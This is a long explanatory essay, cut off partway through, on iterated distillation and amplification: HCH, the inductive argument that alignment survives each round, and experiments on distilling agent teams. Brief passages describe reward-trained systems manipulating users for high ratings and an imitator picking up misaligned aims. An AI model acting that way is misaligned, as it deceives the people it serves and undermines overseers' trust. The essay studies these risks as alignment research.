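# Training One AI to Imitate a Team of Its Own Copies, and How the Imitator Can Diverge from the Team

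## What it means for one model to imitate a team of its own copies

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is a proposed way of training AI systems to become much more capable than the people overseeing them and still do what those people want. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, developed it in the 2010s, partly while at OpenAI. First, many copies of one AI model work together on a task and produce better work than one copy could. Developers then train a single new model to produce the team's work directly, using a fraction of the computation. Copies of the new model form the next team, and the process repeats.

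A model here is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. Anyone with the weights can run many instances of the model at once, and each running instance is a copy. A team, or amplified system, is a group of copies working together on one task, with or without a human directing them. Amplification means making a system more capable by running more copies, running them for longer, or giving them more tools. Distillation means training a model to reproduce the outputs of a system that takes more compute to run. When that system is a team, the model trained to reproduce its outputs is the imitator. A round is one amplification followed by one distillation.

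The usual illustration is a personal assistant. Suppose a human overseer trains a model to do an assistant's job, such as reading instructions, writing emails and making schedules, about as well as she would. The model can do nothing she can't, but it runs faster than she does, and she can run many copies. She has one copy schedule the client's recurring meetings and another balance the client's budget, then combines their results. Her decisions improve because she quickly gets answers to subproblems that would have taken her much longer alone. But this team is slower and more expensive to run than a single copy, so developers train a new model to produce the combined answer directly from the client's request.

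Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, point out that the new model may solve the task in a totally different way from the team, using shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole instead of delegating parts of it. They count this as an advantage, since splitting a problem into pieces and solving each independently can be very inefficient. It also means that we can't infer how the imitator reached its answers from the fact that they match the team's.

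### The loop and its limit

Write A[n] for the model at the end of round n. The scheme is then one line:

A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(A[n]))

If a human H directs the copies, the inner term becomes Amplify(H, A[n]). The Go program AlphaGo Zero learned through a similar loop, with a search algorithm in place of the team.

The starting model doesn't need to be good at the task. In the version that Christiano and colleagues tested, it begins by answering at random, so the first team is effectively the human working alone. The model first learns to answer the questions that the human can answer unaided. The human can then use the model's answers to those questions to answer slightly harder ones, which the model learns next. At each point the team is modestly better than the model alone, and as the model improves, so does the team it is trained to imitate.

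With each round of training, the imitator can stand in for more people, even though the team stays the same size. Suppose every team consists of one human and k copies, imitation is perfect, and A[0] contributes nothing. A[1] then imitates one human. A[2] imitates a human with k helpers who are each as good as a human, or 1 + k people. After n rounds, the imitator stands in for 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹ people, which equals (kⁿ − 1)/(k − 1). With ten copies and six rounds, that is 111,111 people, although each team has only one human and ten copies. This is the sense in which Christiano and colleagues hope for an agent that approximates "an exponentially large team" of copies of the human.

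If the rounds go on forever, the tree of helpers is infinitely deep. Christiano calls this ideal HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Suppose a man named Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as he would if he had the machine. Hugh is then effectively consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. If Hugh were asked for the largest risks in a hundred-page design document, he could give each chapter to a copy, who could give each page to another copy, until a copy far down the tree only has to check a single fact.

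*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes HCH as the fixed point of the loop, where the model and the team built from it give the same answers and another round changes nothing. Reaching it would take unlimited training data, an infinitely large model and endless training time. HCH is still useful as a specification because it separates the question of whether the ideal is worth imitating from the question of how far a real imitator falls short of it. Hubinger's answer to the first depends on which humans are in the tree, how they behave, and whether people can always break a hard task into easier ones. If some problems can be solved only by a flash of insight that no tree of humans can reproduce, HCH will not solve them. On the second question, a real system replaces the perfect machine with a particular prediction algorithm. That algorithm predicts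 what Hugh would say after consulting *its own* predictions, so any error it makes can enter at every level of the tree.

### Why Christiano wanted imitation and not reward

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano defined alignment, specifically intent alignment, as the property that an AI "is trying to do what you want it to do". The definition concerns the AI's aims, not its skill. A house painter who tries to match the colour the owner wants but picks a slightly wrong blue is aligned, while one who paints perfectly but plants a bomb in the wall is not.

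The standard way to push a model past human skill is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model towards outputs that earn a high score. In Go, the score is what people want, but for most useful work nobody can write the real goal down as a score. Developers therefore choose a measurable stand-in, which a strong optimiser can satisfy in ways nobody intended. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a system rewarded for user-reported satisfaction, which may track long-term benefit well enough at first. But a system that maximises reported satisfaction may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

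Imitation has no score of this kind to exploit. In his essay *Against mimicry*, Christiano considers a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do in a situation and does that. Its attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". It will not hatch a scheme to take over the world unless its user would have hatched one in its place, and seeing why takes no theory of what the machine values. A companion essay, *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, traces the safety of a related training game to the same source: the human does all the optimising for results in the world, and the AI only tries to pass for the human. (Christiano nevertheless judged the plain copycat seriously flawed, because a machine that cannot copy its user exactly loses the guarantee.)

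This kind of safety limits ability, because a faithful copy of a person can do only what that person can. It would be a poor replacement for a superhuman optimiser. Christiano's answer is to copy a team made up of a person and many capable helpers. The copy can then do more than the person alone, and it still does only what a trusted system would have done.

*A space of proposals for building safe advanced AI* compares imitative amplification, in which the next model learns to act as the team does, with approval-based amplification, in which it learns from the team's approval of its actions. Approval-based training reintroduces a score for the model to maximize, though a more capable judge now assigns it.

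### The inductive argument

The argument for the scheme has the form of a proof by induction. It starts by assuming that the first model, A[0], is aligned. A team of aligned copies, under a human who wants the right things, should also be aligned, because each copy still makes each decision as a conscientious assistant would. If distillation adds no new aims and loses nothing that matters, the imitator A[1] is aligned. The next team is made of copies of A[1], so the same reasoning applies to A[2] and every later model.

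The argument needs three properties to hold, and they are probably not sufficient even together:

1. Distillation preserves alignment. Given an aligned team, developers can train a much faster model that behaves as the team would have behaved, with no misaligned optimisation of its own and with nothing important lost from what the overseer values.
2. Amplification preserves alignment. Given an aligned model, there is a way of calling on it many times over that reliably avoids creating misaligned optimisation in the group.
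3. Some human experts can amplify without limit. Given assistants about as intelligent as themselves, and as much memory and time as they like, they could eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve.

Ought, a non-profit research group, set out to gather evidence on amplification and on what human experts can achieve by delegating. The subject here is distillation, the step at which an imitator can diverge from its team. The induction requires distillation to succeed in every round. If an imitator picks up a bad aim in round three, every copy in the fourth team will have it, and the human directing that team will be relying on those copies for help.

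The premise also requires more than good average performance. An imitator could match the team on nearly all requests and still fail the first condition if, in the few mismatches, it pursues something the team would have refused to pursue. An imitator that is less skilled than its team at everything could still pass, because the condition concerns intent rather than skill.

### With a human directing the copies, and without one

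In Christiano's original design, every team includes a human, and *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the framework, notes that this stays true however many rounds have gone by. Besides supervising, the human supplies the standard for a good answer, because the scheme has no external measure of one, as Christiano and colleagues explain. That standard exists only in how the human chooses subquestions and combines the subanswers, and the model is supposed to absorb it while learning the skill.

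The boundary between the human's role and the model's isn't fixed, because the human can hand over parts of the job. Christiano and colleagues expected that a sophisticated enough model might even take over choosing useful subquestions. Hubinger suggests letting the model play the human's part for a fixed fraction of the time, or more often when it is confident, and regards this as effectively the same procedure. That seems right only to the extent that the model already acts as the human would, which is what the training has to achieve.

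*AI 2027*, an April 2025 forecast written as a story, removes the human. Its amplified system, Amp(M0), is a model M0 given more resources, so that it thinks for longer or runs as many parallel copies. An equally intensive evaluation keeps only the best answers. Developers then train a new model, M1, to imitate Amp(M0) and reach the same results faster and with less computation. They then repeat the process with M1. The story's fictional company, OpenBrain, makes this work at scale in March 2027. The result is Agent-3, a superhuman programmer, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it.

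Without a human on the team, the standard for a good answer has to come from somewhere else. In *AI 2027*, it comes first from tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, and later from models that have become good at judging less clear-cut work. The starting model also has to be aligned already, because the later teams include no person to supply good intentions. Although the scenario describes distillation as imitation, OpenBrain departs from Christiano's design by carrying it out with reinforcement learning. The loop still raises capability much as Christiano described, but his safety argument for copying doesn't apply because the model is again learning from a reward.

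### Teams and distillation in 2026

Large teams of capable copies were hypothetical when Christiano wrote, but AI companies were running them by late 2026. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports two efforts at Anthropic to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check line by line. In the first, a researcher directed dozens of agents (copies of a model that can use tools and act over many steps) for 11 days. In the second, 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them. One agent led and the other 999 helped, and they claimed tasks and shared notes through a common database. Anthropic gave them a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the earlier effort. The second team could work without a human director partly because proof-checking software checked whether each piece of work was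 correct.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* described a use outside mathematics, with agents working in parallel on data from millions of brain cells.

Earlier results were mixed on whether copies that communicate do better than the same number working alone. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that shared a directory of files with agents that worked independently. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems, a communicating team of k agents succeeded as often as 4k independent ones, and the advantage grew with k. Four communicating agents also compressed a program for recognising handwritten digits to 1,957 bytes, compared with 2,461 for the best previous solution. Independent agents may do better when computation is scarce or when there is no clear measure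 of progress. The second condition matters for IDA because Christiano intended it mainly for tasks that lack such a measure.

Distillation has become routine as well. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) treats it as an ordinary step after reinforcement learning for combining several specialist models into one, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes doing this with twelve specialists. Those twelve don't work as a team, because the system sends each training prompt to exactly one of them and the student learns to match that one. *AgentArk* (2026) comes closer to Christiano's second step because it distils the reasoning of several interacting agents into a single agent. In its experiments, smaller models learned to approximate that reasoning across a range of tasks. To turn this into IDA, developers would build the next team out of copies of the student and train again.

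## How the imitator is trained

An imitator learns from recorded examples of the team's work. Each example pairs a question with something the team produced in response, and training adjusts the imitator's weights to make that response more likely. Developers choose which questions to ask, how the team works on them, how much of the work to keep in each example, and how to score the imitator's output against the team's.

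### From a question to a training example

Christiano and colleagues worked through these choices for a system that answers questions. The system draws a question Q at random from a distribution D. The human H thinks of a subquestion Q₁ that would help, and a copy of the current model X gives a subanswer A₁. After reading it H asks another subquestion, and carries on for a fixed number of steps, k, before writing a final answer A. The record of all this is a transcript:

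τ = (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A)

One test problem uses a fixed rearrangement of 64 items. Suppose Q asks where item 5 ends up after six applications of the rearrangement. H asks one copy where item 5 goes after three applications, and the copy answers "position 40". H then asks another copy where the item in position 40 goes after three more, gets "position 12", and gives 12 as the final answer. The transcript contains both subquestions and both replies, but X trains only on the original question and the final answer, 12.

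H splits the question only once, and the copies answer their subquestions directly, so each example takes a handful of model calls. Repeating the process allows deeper splitting, because once X can answer for six applications, a later team can use X to answer for twelve.

The choice of D matters because the imitator has to learn the subquestions as well as the questions people care about. If D held only questions about six applications, X would never practise questions about three, and the copies would guess at every subquestion. Christiano and colleagues chose D so that every subquestion had a reasonable chance of appearing as a question in its own right. For a real task, the designer would have to work out which subquestions the questions of interest lead to.

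### Training on answers or on transcripts

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and it gives a probability to every token that could come next. The usual training loss, the negative log-likelihood, is small when the model gives high probability to the tokens in the example. An imitator that sees only the team's final answers minimises

L_answer(θ) = −E[ Σₜ log p_θ(aₜ | Q, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁) ]

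where θ stands for the imitator's weights, aₜ for the t-th token of the team's answer, and E for the average over questions. With natural logarithms, a token to which the imitator gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one to which it gave probability 0.1 adds 2.3.

To train on the full transcript, developers add a term for z, everything the team wrote between the question and the answer:

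L_transcript(θ) = −E[ Σₜ log p_θ(zₜ | Q, z₁, …, zₜ₋₁) + Σₜ log p_θ(aₜ | Q, z, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁) ]

Some of the text in a transcript isn't the team's own. If an agent searches the web, the search results appear in the record, and an imitator has no reason to learn to write search results. *WebDancer* (2025), which trains agents to look for information online, leaves these tokens out of the sum and divides the loss by the number that remain. The imitator still reads the results when it predicts what comes after them. (Both losses use text that the team wrote. In on-policy distillation, as *Agentic-OPD* (2026) describes it, the teacher instead scores text that the student wrote.)

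The two losses produce different imitators. An imitator trained on answers has to reach 12 without writing anything down, but it can use its own method. Training on transcripts makes the imitator write out intermediate steps every time it runs, which takes more compute but lets it work through the problem in stages. Christiano and colleagues trained on answers and discarded the decomposition.

Seeing the transcript can also reduce the number of examples a learner needs. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) reviews results for a simplified setting in which one fixed rule generates each of T reasoning steps. The number of examples needed grows at most with the logarithm of T if the learner sees every step, but it can grow in proportion to T if the learner sees only the last one. The intuition is that a wrong final answer could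 come from a mistake at any step, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

### AlphaGo Zero

The same kind of loop had already worked in Go. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, has one neural network that takes a board position and outputs a probability p for each move, along with an estimate of who will win. To choose a move, the program runs a tree search, which tries out many possible continuations and concentrates on moves with a high p. The search produces a new set of move probabilities, π, based on how often it explored each move.

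Because the search looks ahead, π is usually a better guide than p. Suppose the network gives a move a 10% chance, and the search, having followed up the consequences, gives it 60%. Training then pushes the network's figure up towards 60%, using the loss

−Σₘ π(m) log p(m)

summed over the legal moves m. Training also pushes the network's estimate of the winner towards the actual result of the game. The next search starts from the improved network and so finds better moves still. The process settles when the network already predicts what the search would choose.

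The loss is a version of L_answer, with the search's probabilities in place of a single recorded answer. The network learns to predict these probabilities without being trained on the continuations that the search evaluated to produce them.

But in Go, unlike in most work, the rules determine who won, so the search always has an outside standard to aim at. Christiano and colleagues wanted to know whether a similar loop would remain stable when the only standard was how someone splits questions and combines the answers.

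### The 2018 experiments

Asking a person to direct the team for every training example would be far too expensive. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second model, H′, to imitate the person's part of the job. Their system runs four processes at the same time:

1. H and copies of X answer randomly drawn questions, and the system stores the transcripts.
2. H′ trains on these transcripts to predict each subquestion that H asks and each final answer that H gives.
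3. H′ takes H's place, answers many more questions with the help of copies of X, and the system stores each question with its answer.
4. X trains on those pairs of questions and answers.

H′ is trained with a transcript loss that covers only H's decisions, while X is trained with the answer loss. H′ needs continual retraining because the subanswers it has to respond to change as X improves. Training isn't divided into separate rounds, and X is always learning from a team of its own recent versions. To steady training, the team's copies ran on weights averaged over about the last 1,000 training batches.

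*Training the Orchestrator* (2026), a recent paper related to H′, trains a coordinator for a group of planning agents. Each decision is a single token that names which of 21 agents to call next. The method keeps only the runs in which outside software confirmed that the final plan was valid. This reduces the compute needed to train the coordinator, but it doesn't replace the team, because the other agents still have to run.

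In the 2018 experiments, a hand-written algorithm played H instead of a person. OpenAI explained at the time that a real human would have introduced complications. All five tasks have known solutions, so the researchers could check the results, but the system had no access to the solutions during training.

| Task | Question | How H splits it | Times the system consulted H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powers | Where does an item go after k rearrangements? | Ask about half as many rearrangements, twice | 7,000 |
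| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined in terms of other variables? | Look up its definition and evaluate each input | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that match a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
| Union find | What label belongs to the group that contains a given point? | Find a point on the path to the label and ask about that point | 20,000 |
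| Shortest path | How far apart are two points in a network? | Find the first step of the route and ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |

Compared with an identical model trained on the true answers, the model that learned from its own team solved all five tasks with "at worst a modest slowdown". It also needed about twice as much computation per question, because the team had to run to produce the answers. Each answer took between 3 and 10 calls to X and H′, and X trained on each answer about ten times before the system discarded it.

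Learning from true answers took tens of millions of examples, compared with the tens of thousands of consultations with H in the table. The second figure leaves out the enormous number of questions and answers that H′ and the copies of X produced for X to train on. The method therefore saves the expert's time but uses more computation. This is worthwhile if the expert is a person, and it is the only option if no one can supply the true answers.

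On the permutation task, the team quickly became almost perfect at two or three rearrangements, where H needs no help from X, and then worked up to 63. At every depth, X was less accurate than the team it was imitating. The team was slightly less accurate at each depth than X had been one level below, because the team needs several correct subanswers to get one answer right.

These results are evidence that the training is stable when each question splits neatly and H always splits it correctly. Christiano and colleagues said the results are not evidence about whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn the messier ways people would do it.

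### What a team adds that more data would not

If a person can already do a task and will do it millions of times, the imitator can learn from that person's examples and the team is unnecessary. But more examples from the same demonstrator only bring the imitator closer to that demonstrator, and each extra example helps less than the one before. Amplification improves the demonstrator instead. It is usually more efficient to train the imitator until it is reasonably good, build a better team for it to learn from, and repeat, than to try to make it copy a single demonstrator perfectly.

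This also explains how a loop that starts with one person could outperform other people. Suppose each round of amplification only doubles the time the person has to think about a question, starting from one day. After 13 rounds, the imitator gives the answers that the person would reach in 8,192 days, or more than 22 years. Someone who knew nothing about a subject could learn it in that time, and could then answer questions better than a specialist who has only a day.

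The argument works only if slow, explicit reasoning can reproduce what the specialist does by intuition. It also doesn't specify a round at which the imitator reaches human level. A model might be well ahead of people at mathematics but still behind them at judging social situations, because its architecture or training data favoured mathematics.

If each team has one human and two copies, then by the earlier formula A[n] stands in for 2ⁿ − 1 people, which gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. On AXRP, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes described the same idea in terms of depth, saying that each new model imitates a tree of helpers one level deeper than the last.

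The permutation task fits this count. Working out any number of rearrangements from 32 to 63 by splitting all the way down takes one run of H's rule at the top, then 2, 4, 8 and 16 runs on the levels below, for a total of 31, or 2⁵ − 1. After training, X gives the answer without any of these runs.

Filling a ten-level tree with real people would take 1,023 people per question, or more than ten million pieces of human work for 10,000 training questions. If developers instead train a new model at each level, each of the ten rounds needs one human per question, for a total of 100,000 pieces of work. A model like H′ would reduce that further. These savings assume that each imitator is as good as the team it copies.

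### What AgentArk found when it distilled debates

The 2018 models were small and learned artificial puzzles from scratch. In 2026, *AgentArk* ran a similar distillation step on pretrained language models. Five copies of one model each solved a problem themselves rather than delegating, then read one another's reasoning and revised their own over up to three rounds. Another model compared the final answers with the known correct ones and discarded the solutions with wrong answers. This left about two million reasoning traces for some 342,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and medicine.

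*AgentArk* compared three ways of training the student:

- Reasoning-enhanced fine-tuning minimises the transcript loss on one successful line of reasoning and its answer.
- Data augmentation uses the same kind of loss on up to three correct solutions to each problem, which another model has picked out because they take different approaches.
- Process-aware distillation trains a separate model to score individual reasoning steps, giving higher scores to steps that fit the debate's consensus, and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the student's score.

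The debaters were copies of Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion weights, and the students had between 0.6 and 8 billion. Across all the experiments, distillation improved the single model by 4.8% on average, leaving it slightly behind the debating team. The table gives scores on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level arithmetic problems, for students trained on it. The "answers only" column shows a separate baseline that trained on the benchmark's own answers without any reasoning.

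| Student | Before training | Answers only | Reasoning-enhanced | Data augmentation | Process-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 88.2 | 81.4 | 86.7 | 87.1 | 89.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 75.3 | 63.6 | 75.8 | 77.8 | 76.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 51.1 | 56.6 | 63.2 | 66.3 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1 | 59.6 | 69.7 | 70.8 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41.9 | 37.9 | 39.0 | 48.7 | 42.8 |

Training on answers alone made four of the five students worse, and all five did better with the reasoning included. This is the clearest evidence here for using transcripts, at least for models that already reason in writing. Such a model may lose some of that habit if training rewards it for giving a number without reasoning first. Answers alone did help on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions that depend more on factual knowledge. Training on that benchmark's answers raised Qwen3-8B's score from 59.7 to 63.0.

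Process-aware distillation was the only method that improved every student in the table, though data augmentation produced larger gains in four of the five. Process-aware distillation also took the most computation, at about 20 hours on eight high-end graphics processors, compared with 6 hours on one for reasoning-enhanced fine-tuning of an 8-billion-weight student. More importantly for IDA, the student learns to earn a score from another model, not only to imitate, so Christiano's reason for trusting a copy doesn't apply to it.

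A low imitation loss didn't guarantee the best reasoning. *AgentArk* measured how well the 0.6-billion-weight students predicted held-out worked solutions, using perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. Data augmentation lowered perplexity the most, from 1.92 to 1.56, while process-aware distillation lowered it to 1.80. Yet an automatic grader scored the process-aware students much higher for coherent reasoning, at 3.96 against 3.07.

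The average improvement was 4–6% on tests from the same benchmark as the training questions, but only 1–3% on tests from a different one. After process-aware training on GSM8K, for example, the five students improved on the medical questions by 0.4 to 3.9 points. Some skill carried over to quite different work. After training only on arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B improved from 14.9 to 17.8 on a measure of how closely its meeting summaries matched reference summaries.

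Most of these students learned from a team of much larger models, so their gains come from both the debate and a better teacher. IDA needs a model to improve by imitating a team of *its own* copies. *AgentArk* has one such case, in which both the debaters and the student were Qwen3-8B. The student started at 88.2 on GSM8K. After training on that dataset, it scored 87.1 with reasoning-enhanced fine-tuning and 86.4 with data augmentation, which only imitate, and 88.4 with process-aware distillation, which uses a reward. A model that already gets 88% right has limited room to improve, and a short debate is a weak form of amplification, so I wouldn't read this as a refutation of IDA. Still, it is the closest these experiments come to a full round of IDA, and it produced almost no gain.

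### Distilling teams that use tools

Other projects have distilled teams whose members have different jobs. An early example is MAGDi (2024), which *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes as training a student on the graph of interactions among several agents. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of systems that carry out research tasks, treats multi-agent distillation as a separate technique. A typical teacher team has a planner, an agent that calls tools and an agent that checks the work, and the student learns to do all three jobs.

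In *Chain-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned the work of existing multi-agent systems into single continuous transcripts. A student trained on these transcripts switches between roles, such as planner and searcher, within one stream of text. The researchers filtered out trivial and incorrect cases in four stages, leaving 16,433 transcripts. They fine-tuned the student on these, then used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They report that the resulting model performed competitively and used 84.6% fewer tokens than traditional multi-agent systems. It scored 55.3% on GAIA, a test of general assistants that often requires web search.

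Distillation is meant to save tokens, and here the saving is large. The performance is harder to credit to imitation, because the last stage of training rewarded correct results and could have taught the model things that no team had shown it. *Chain-of-Agents* and *AgentArk* also discard incorrect work, so their students learn from examples that are right more often than the real team is. This filtering is sensible when the right answers are available, but they aren't for the tasks Christiano had in mind, so the imitator would have to be trained on the team's mistakes as well as its correct work.

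A text transcript may also leave out some of what made a team successful. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) points out that an agent's knowledge can be spread across the model's behaviour, the files and other artifacts it has built up, and the decisions made while it runs. A student that receives only the conversation might need those files too.

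*Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) performs distillation at the time of use. Several agents attempt a problem, and the method uses their attempts to update a small set of weights added to a frozen model. The adapted model then writes the final solution. Even attempts that reach the wrong answer can contribute useful steps. This is closer to combining a team's work on one problem than to IDA, where the imitator should handle new problems without calling the team again.

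### A theorem about distilling a majority vote

None of these experiments guarantees that the student will match its team. In November 2026, Altabaa and colleagues proved such a guarantee for a simple kind of team, whose members vote on every token.

The setting starts with a class F of generators, which are fixed rules that take the text so far and return the next token. An unknown generator in F, written f*, has produced n demonstrations, each a chain of T tokens. The method draws random samples from the demonstrations, with replacement, and fits to each sample a generator that reproduces every chain in that sample exactly. To answer a new prompt, the fitted generators vote on the first token, then on the second given the first, and so on.

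The team needs only

N = max(4, ⌈log₂(2T/δ)⌉)

members, where δ is the chance of failure that one is willing to accept. For δ = 5%, that is 16 members for chains of 1,000 tokens and 26 for chains of a million. The main theorem bounds the probability that the vote gets even one token of a new chain wrong. With probability at least 1 − δ, this is at most a constant times

(d + log(1/δ)) / n

where d, the graph dimension, measures how flexible the class F is. The length of the chain doesn't appear. A single generator that fits all the demonstrations may go wrong somewhere in a long chain, but different generators tend to go wrong at different steps, so at any given step most of the votes are usually correct.

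Running N generators for every token is expensive, so the researchers distil them. They draw n_u fresh prompts, let the team write a chain for each, and choose the generator in F that exactly reproduces as many of those chains as possible. Nobody has to supply correct answers for these prompts. If the team errs on a fraction ε of prompts, then with probability at least 1 − δ the student errs on at most

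5ε + (9/n_u) · (d log(2n_u T + 1) + log(8/δ))

The second term shrinks as the number of unlabelled prompts, n_u, grows. When n_u is at least n log(nT), the student's error is of the same order as the bound for the team. For n = 10,000 demonstrations and chains of T = 1,000 tokens, that minimum is about 161,000 unlabelled prompts.

The factor of 5 is derived as follows. The team agrees with f* except on a fraction ε of prompts, so f* would miss at most about 2ε of the team's sampled chains, allowing for an unlucky sample. The student is the best fit in F, so it misses no more than f* does. The student's miss rate can double to 4ε on new prompts, and the prompts on which the team was wrong add another ε.

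The proof of this second result works for any teacher with a low error rate, whether or not it uses voting, so in principle the teacher could be a team that delegates and debates. But the proof relies on strong assumptions. The generators must be deterministic, while language models usually sample their output at random. The fresh prompts must come from the same distribution as the prompts used to judge the student. Training must also find the best-fitting generator in the class, which ordinary neural network training doesn't guarantee.

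For IDA, the most demanding assumption is that f* belongs to F. This means that a single generator of the same kind as the student can produce every correct chain, so the team's only advantage is that it makes fewer mistakes while learning to produce them. A team in Christiano's scheme is supposed to solve problems that its members can't solve alone, but the theorem covers such a team only if one model of the student's size could do everything the team does.

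## When the imitator cannot do what the team does

If no model of the imitator's size can do everything the team does, no amount of training data will make the imitator match the team. The capacity gap is what the team can do that the imitator cannot represent or compute.

The imitator may be unable to represent everything the team knows. A network of fixed size can hold only so many facts and skills in its weights, while a team can also draw on its members' working notes, shared files and tools. The imitator may also be unable to do enough computation for each answer. A language model runs the same sequence of layers for every token it writes, however hard the question is, while a team can spend a week on a hard question. Adding weights makes room for more knowledge, but an imitator that knows everything the team knows may still have too few steps to use it.

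### Calculations without a shortcut

If you start with 3 and repeatedly square the number, divide by 77 and keep the remainder, you get 9, 4, 16, 25 and then 9 again. The sequence repeats every four steps, so anyone who notices this can immediately tell that the millionth remainder is 25. An imitator could learn a shortcut like this one.

If 77 is replaced with the product of two secret prime numbers, each hundreds of digits long, the sequence takes far too long to repeat. Cryptographers have designed puzzles on the assumption that nobody can skip ahead without knowing the primes. Each squaring needs the result of the one before it, so extra helpers don't speed up the work. A team can still finish, because one copy can do a thousand squarings and hand the result to the next copy. An imitator that must answer immediately can do only as many steps in a row as its layers provide, far fewer than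 a million, so it would have to guess.

Computer scientists describe this limit with circuits, which are networks of simple operations. A circuit's depth is the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the previous one. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) draws on proofs that transformers, the design behind most language models, amount to circuits of constant depth if their number of layers and numerical precision are fixed. Making such a network wider lets it do more at the same time but adds no depth. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) notes that, under widely believed conjectures, some problems that an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable time have no low-depth circuit. The claim that some calculations have no shortcut therefore rests partly on conjecture.

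*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves limits of this kind for any transformer without its written reasoning, however it was trained, and tests them on small models. The test problems resemble a shell game, in which someone shuffles a few cups many times and the player must say how they end up. Models that wrote out their reasoning reached perfect accuracy at every game length, but fell to chance when the researchers erased that reasoning. Those that never wrote anything down did well on short games, but their accuracy dropped to the predicted ceiling once the game had more moves than their layers could track.

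Letting the imitator reason in writing therefore changes what it can do in principle. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that a transformer of constant depth can simulate any circuit of T operations if it may write T intermediate steps. An imitator trained on the team's transcripts could work through the million squarings by writing down each remainder. It would avoid the team's overhead, such as messages between copies and repeated reading of the same material, but would still have to do the million steps. *Ceiling of a Task* also proves that no shallow computation can produce, even approximately, the reasoning that lifts a model above its ceiling. So the developers can't avoid those steps by training the imitator to write a quick summary. These proofs show that a suitable network exists, but not whether ordinary training would find it.

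### What System 2 Distillation could compress

For most useful work, nobody knows in advance how much of the team's reasoning a model can do without. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*. System 1 and System 2 are psychologists' terms for fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. The researchers had Llama-2-70B-chat, a language model with 70 billion weights, answer questions using methods that involve intermediate text. They kept the answers that stayed the same across repeated attempts, or after a change to the question that should not affect the answer, and discarded the intermediate text. Then, without using an answer key, they trained the same model to give those answers directly.

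They tried four methods. Rephrase and Respond restates the question before answering it. System 2 Attention rewrites the prompt to remove irrelevant or biased material. Branch-Solve-Merge, used here to judge which of two answers is better, lists criteria, scores the answers on each criterion in a separate call, and averages the scores. Chain of thought has the model reason step by step.

| Method and task | Answering directly | Full method | After distillation | Tokens, full method | Tokens, distilled |
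|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase and Respond, joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% | 42 | 26 |
| Rephrase and Respond, tracking a coin through several flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% | 112 | 50 |
| System 2 Attention, trivia with biased prompts | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% | 147 | 56 |
| Branch-Solve-Merge, agreement with human judges | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% | 2,118 | 4 |
| Chain of thought, GSM8K arithmetic problems | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% | 270 | 18 |

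Branch-Solve-Merge is the closest of these methods to a team, and its distilled judge needed four tokens instead of about 2,100 while agreeing with people more often than its teacher did. The separate calls don't depend on each other, so the method needs few sequential steps, which suits a network that does many computations in parallel. Filtering probably explains much of the improvement over the teacher, since the distilled judge trained only on verdicts that stayed the same when the two answers swapped places. On the last-letter task, Yu and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 98.0% to 87.5% without filtering.

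On arithmetic, the student did no better than a model answering directly, even though 56.8% of the training answers were right. These problems take only a few steps, fewer than the model has layers, so the theorems about depth don't explain the failure. A likelier reason is that little about the steps can be inferred from the final number. Yu and colleagues also describe another group's method, which gradually removes the written steps during training. It helped a great deal but still did worse than writing the steps out.

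Researchers had already found the same thing in two 2021 experiments. In one, described in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), a model with 6 billion weights learned to answer GSM8K questions without intermediate steps, and its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. In the other, a code-writing model's success rate fell by a factor of two to three with each operation added to a chain. At that rate, five more operations would leave between 1/32 and 1/243 of the original success rate.

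### How much newer models can do without writing

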